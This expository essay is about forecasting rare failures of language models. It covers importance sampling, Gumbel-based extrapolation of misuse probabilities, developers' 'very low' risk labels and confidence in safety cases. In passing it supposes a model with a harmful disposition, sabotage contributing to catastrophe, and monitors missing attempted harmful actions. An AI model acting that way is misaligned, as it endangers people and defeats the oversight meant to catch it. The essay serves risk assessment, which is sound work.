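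One of Wu and Hilton's approaches was importance sampling. A tester draws inputs likely to produce the rare token, then gives each a lower weight to correct for drawing it too often. If the tester makes the relevant inputs 100,000 times as common, and 1,000 of 10,000 draws are such inputs, each counts as 1/100,000 of an observation. The estimate is then 0.01 in 10,000, or 1 in a million. Their other approach was to extrapolate from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. In two small models, importance sampling had average errors between 2.2 and 3.3 on their scale, compared with 3.8 to 6.1 for extrapolation and more than 6 for a constant guess.

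Importance sampling needs no assumption about the shape of the tail (the rarest and most dangerous cases), but its estimate will usually be too low if the search misses any kind of input that produces the token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) keeps the same target but samples internal activations, because text is discrete and hard to adjust in small steps. It also distinguishes finding one failure from estimating its probability.

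In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, study whole replies and real kinds of misuse. For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model's reply shows some unwanted behaviour. This "elicitation probability" is r(x), with the behaviour counted as the failure. It is often tiny but above zero, so a request can provide information about risk even if no reply to it has yet shown the behaviour.

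Their method uses the ten test requests with the highest values of r. It gives each a score

ψ = −log(−log r)

and fits a straight line relating ψ to the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. Extreme value theory gives some support for this, because the largest values in big samples tend towards one of three mathematical shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of them, the Gumbel. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log r for the riskiest request by a constant factor. In the invented example below, the factor is 2/3.

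| Number of requests | Probability that the riskiest one fails | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Tests |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Tests |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against sets of up to 90,000 requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72 per cent were. The average error there was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands, although the probabilities involved were very small. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test requests.

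The method's main assumption is the straight line, and a hidden fault could make that assumption false. Suppose that 1 request in 50,000 contains an unusual account number that always makes the assistant fail. A test set of 1,000 requests has a 98 per cent probability of containing no such requests, and a line fitted to the other requests can't predict the failures they cause. In a month with a million requests, the company should expect about 20 failures from this fault. The method also has nothing to extrapolate if the assistant uses a fixed seed and passes every test, because every measured r is then 0.

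Jones and colleagues also assume that test requests come from the same distribution as later ones, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt their requests to the model. They stopped at a thousandfold increase in requests because checking a forecast for billions would have cost too much.

For those who accept r(x) as a chance, the result is a forecast about chances. The line predicts how large r will be for requests that nobody has sent yet, and this prediction can be wrong even if each r is objective. De Finetti's followers can use the same line and judge it by the same errors.

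However, an engineer should adjust the forecast for past errors before adopting it as her credence. Suppose the forecast is 1 in 10,000, and past errors give her 50 per cent credence that this is right, 25 per cent that the true value is ten times higher, and 25 per cent that it is ten times lower. The average weighted by these credences is about 3 in 10,000, three times the forecast, because the possible higher value raises the average far more than the equally likely lower value reduces it.

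### What "very low risk" could mean

For a catastrophe that has never happened, there may be no smaller failures to extrapolate from. Developers have mostly described such risks in words. Anthropic argued in a 2026 report that the overall risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning actions by the model that contribute to a later catastrophe, was "very low but not negligible". Its *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), which describes the tests done before release, said the model posed "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

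Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reported no new concerning alignment properties compared with Fable 5, a model whose risk Anthropic had rated "very low". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 5*, the card rated the risk from Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", an earlier Anthropic model. "Very low" therefore covers a range of risks, and a model's risk can rise within that range without a change of label.

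If no model has caused a catastrophe, the frequency is 0 for every model, so a finite frequentist can't say that Sonnet 5 is riskier than its predecessors. A best-system theorist might find no chance either, unless the catastrophe's chance follows from more common events, such as how often a model attempts harmful actions and how often monitors miss them.

On a propensity reading, the rating describes the model together with its users and safeguards. Training has already determined whether the model has a harmful disposition, but whether such a disposition would lead to catastrophe may still be open. Suppose assessors have 1 per cent credence that the model has the disposition, and the chance of a catastrophe this year would be 1 in 1,000 if it does. Their credence in a catastrophe is then 1 in 100,000. They could reach the same figure for a model that certainly has a harmful disposition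 but operates under much stronger safeguards. Discovering the disposition would raise the estimated risk only for the first model, much as a single failure would for the meter reader.

The rating is easiest to understand as a credence, since people can have credences about an event that will happen at most once. Comparisons such as "higher than for previous Sonnet models" also make sense without a number. But outcomes will hardly ever show that such a credence was poor. If one assessor gives a model a 1 in 100 probability of causing a catastrophe, another gives 1 in 100,000, and nothing happens, the second assessor's estimate made that outcome only about 1 per cent more probable than the first's did.

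The difference between those numbers still matters for decisions. If a developer releases ten models whose risks are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is nearly 10 per cent if each model's risk is 1 in 100, but about 1 in 10,000 if each model's risk is 1 in 100,000. A regulator who would accept the second figure might well refuse the first, and she can't tell from the words "very low" which one she is accepting.

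### Putting numbers on a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how to attach a probability to such a case. Following Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the paper treats confidence as a degree of belief in the argument's main claim, separate from any probability within the claim. Its analogy is a forecaster who says it will be sunny tomorrow and whose sunny forecasts have been right 19 times in 20, which gives 95 per cent confidence in the forecast. Developers of new AI systems don't yet have a comparable record of safety cases that turned out right or wrong.

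Barrett and colleagues examined part of an argument that a model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. This part had seven components, all of which had to hold. They combined the confidence in each component in two ways. The product method multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the components are independent. The "sum of doubts" method subtracts the total doubt across the components from 1, which gives a minimum probability that all seven hold, even if they are not independent.

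| Confidence in each of seven components | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

They concluded that assessors would find it very hard to justify 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, especially one that concerns future events. A complete safety case has many more than seven components. With 70 components, the product method gives only 61 per cent confidence overall, even if confidence in each is 99.3 per cent.

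Barrett and colleagues note that an argument with a different structure might give better results. For example, if two independent arguments each have an 80 per cent probability of establishing the same claim, there is a 96 per cent probability that at least one succeeds. But both may rest on the same mistaken assumption, and adding more arguments that share it would not remove that doubt, so Littlewood and Rushby's C applies here too.

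Barrett and colleagues also worry that the starting numbers are subjective and that outsiders can't reproduce them. They propose a version of the Delphi method in which language models take the place of human experts, giving estimates and revising them after seeing one another's reasoning. Other people could then inspect every step and repeat the process, but the estimates wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, because different models often make the same mistakes. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to produce credible numbers at all, though they thought the attempt improved a safety case by exposing its weak points.

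A developer can also choose between a strong claim held with less confidence, such as "The model poses no cyber risk," and a weaker claim held with more, such as "The probability of more than a billion dollars of damage is at most 1 in 1,000." Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that anyone defending such a probability include it in the claim, so that the argument has to justify it.

The decision-maker still needs both numbers. Suppose the estimated risk of a catastrophe in a safety case is 1 in a million, and she is 95 per cent confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, she thinks the risk could be 1 in 1,000. Her overall credence in a catastrophe should then be about 51 in a million, with 50 of those coming from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Halving her doubt about the argument would nearly halve her total, a far larger reduction than she would get from halving the estimate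 in the safety case.
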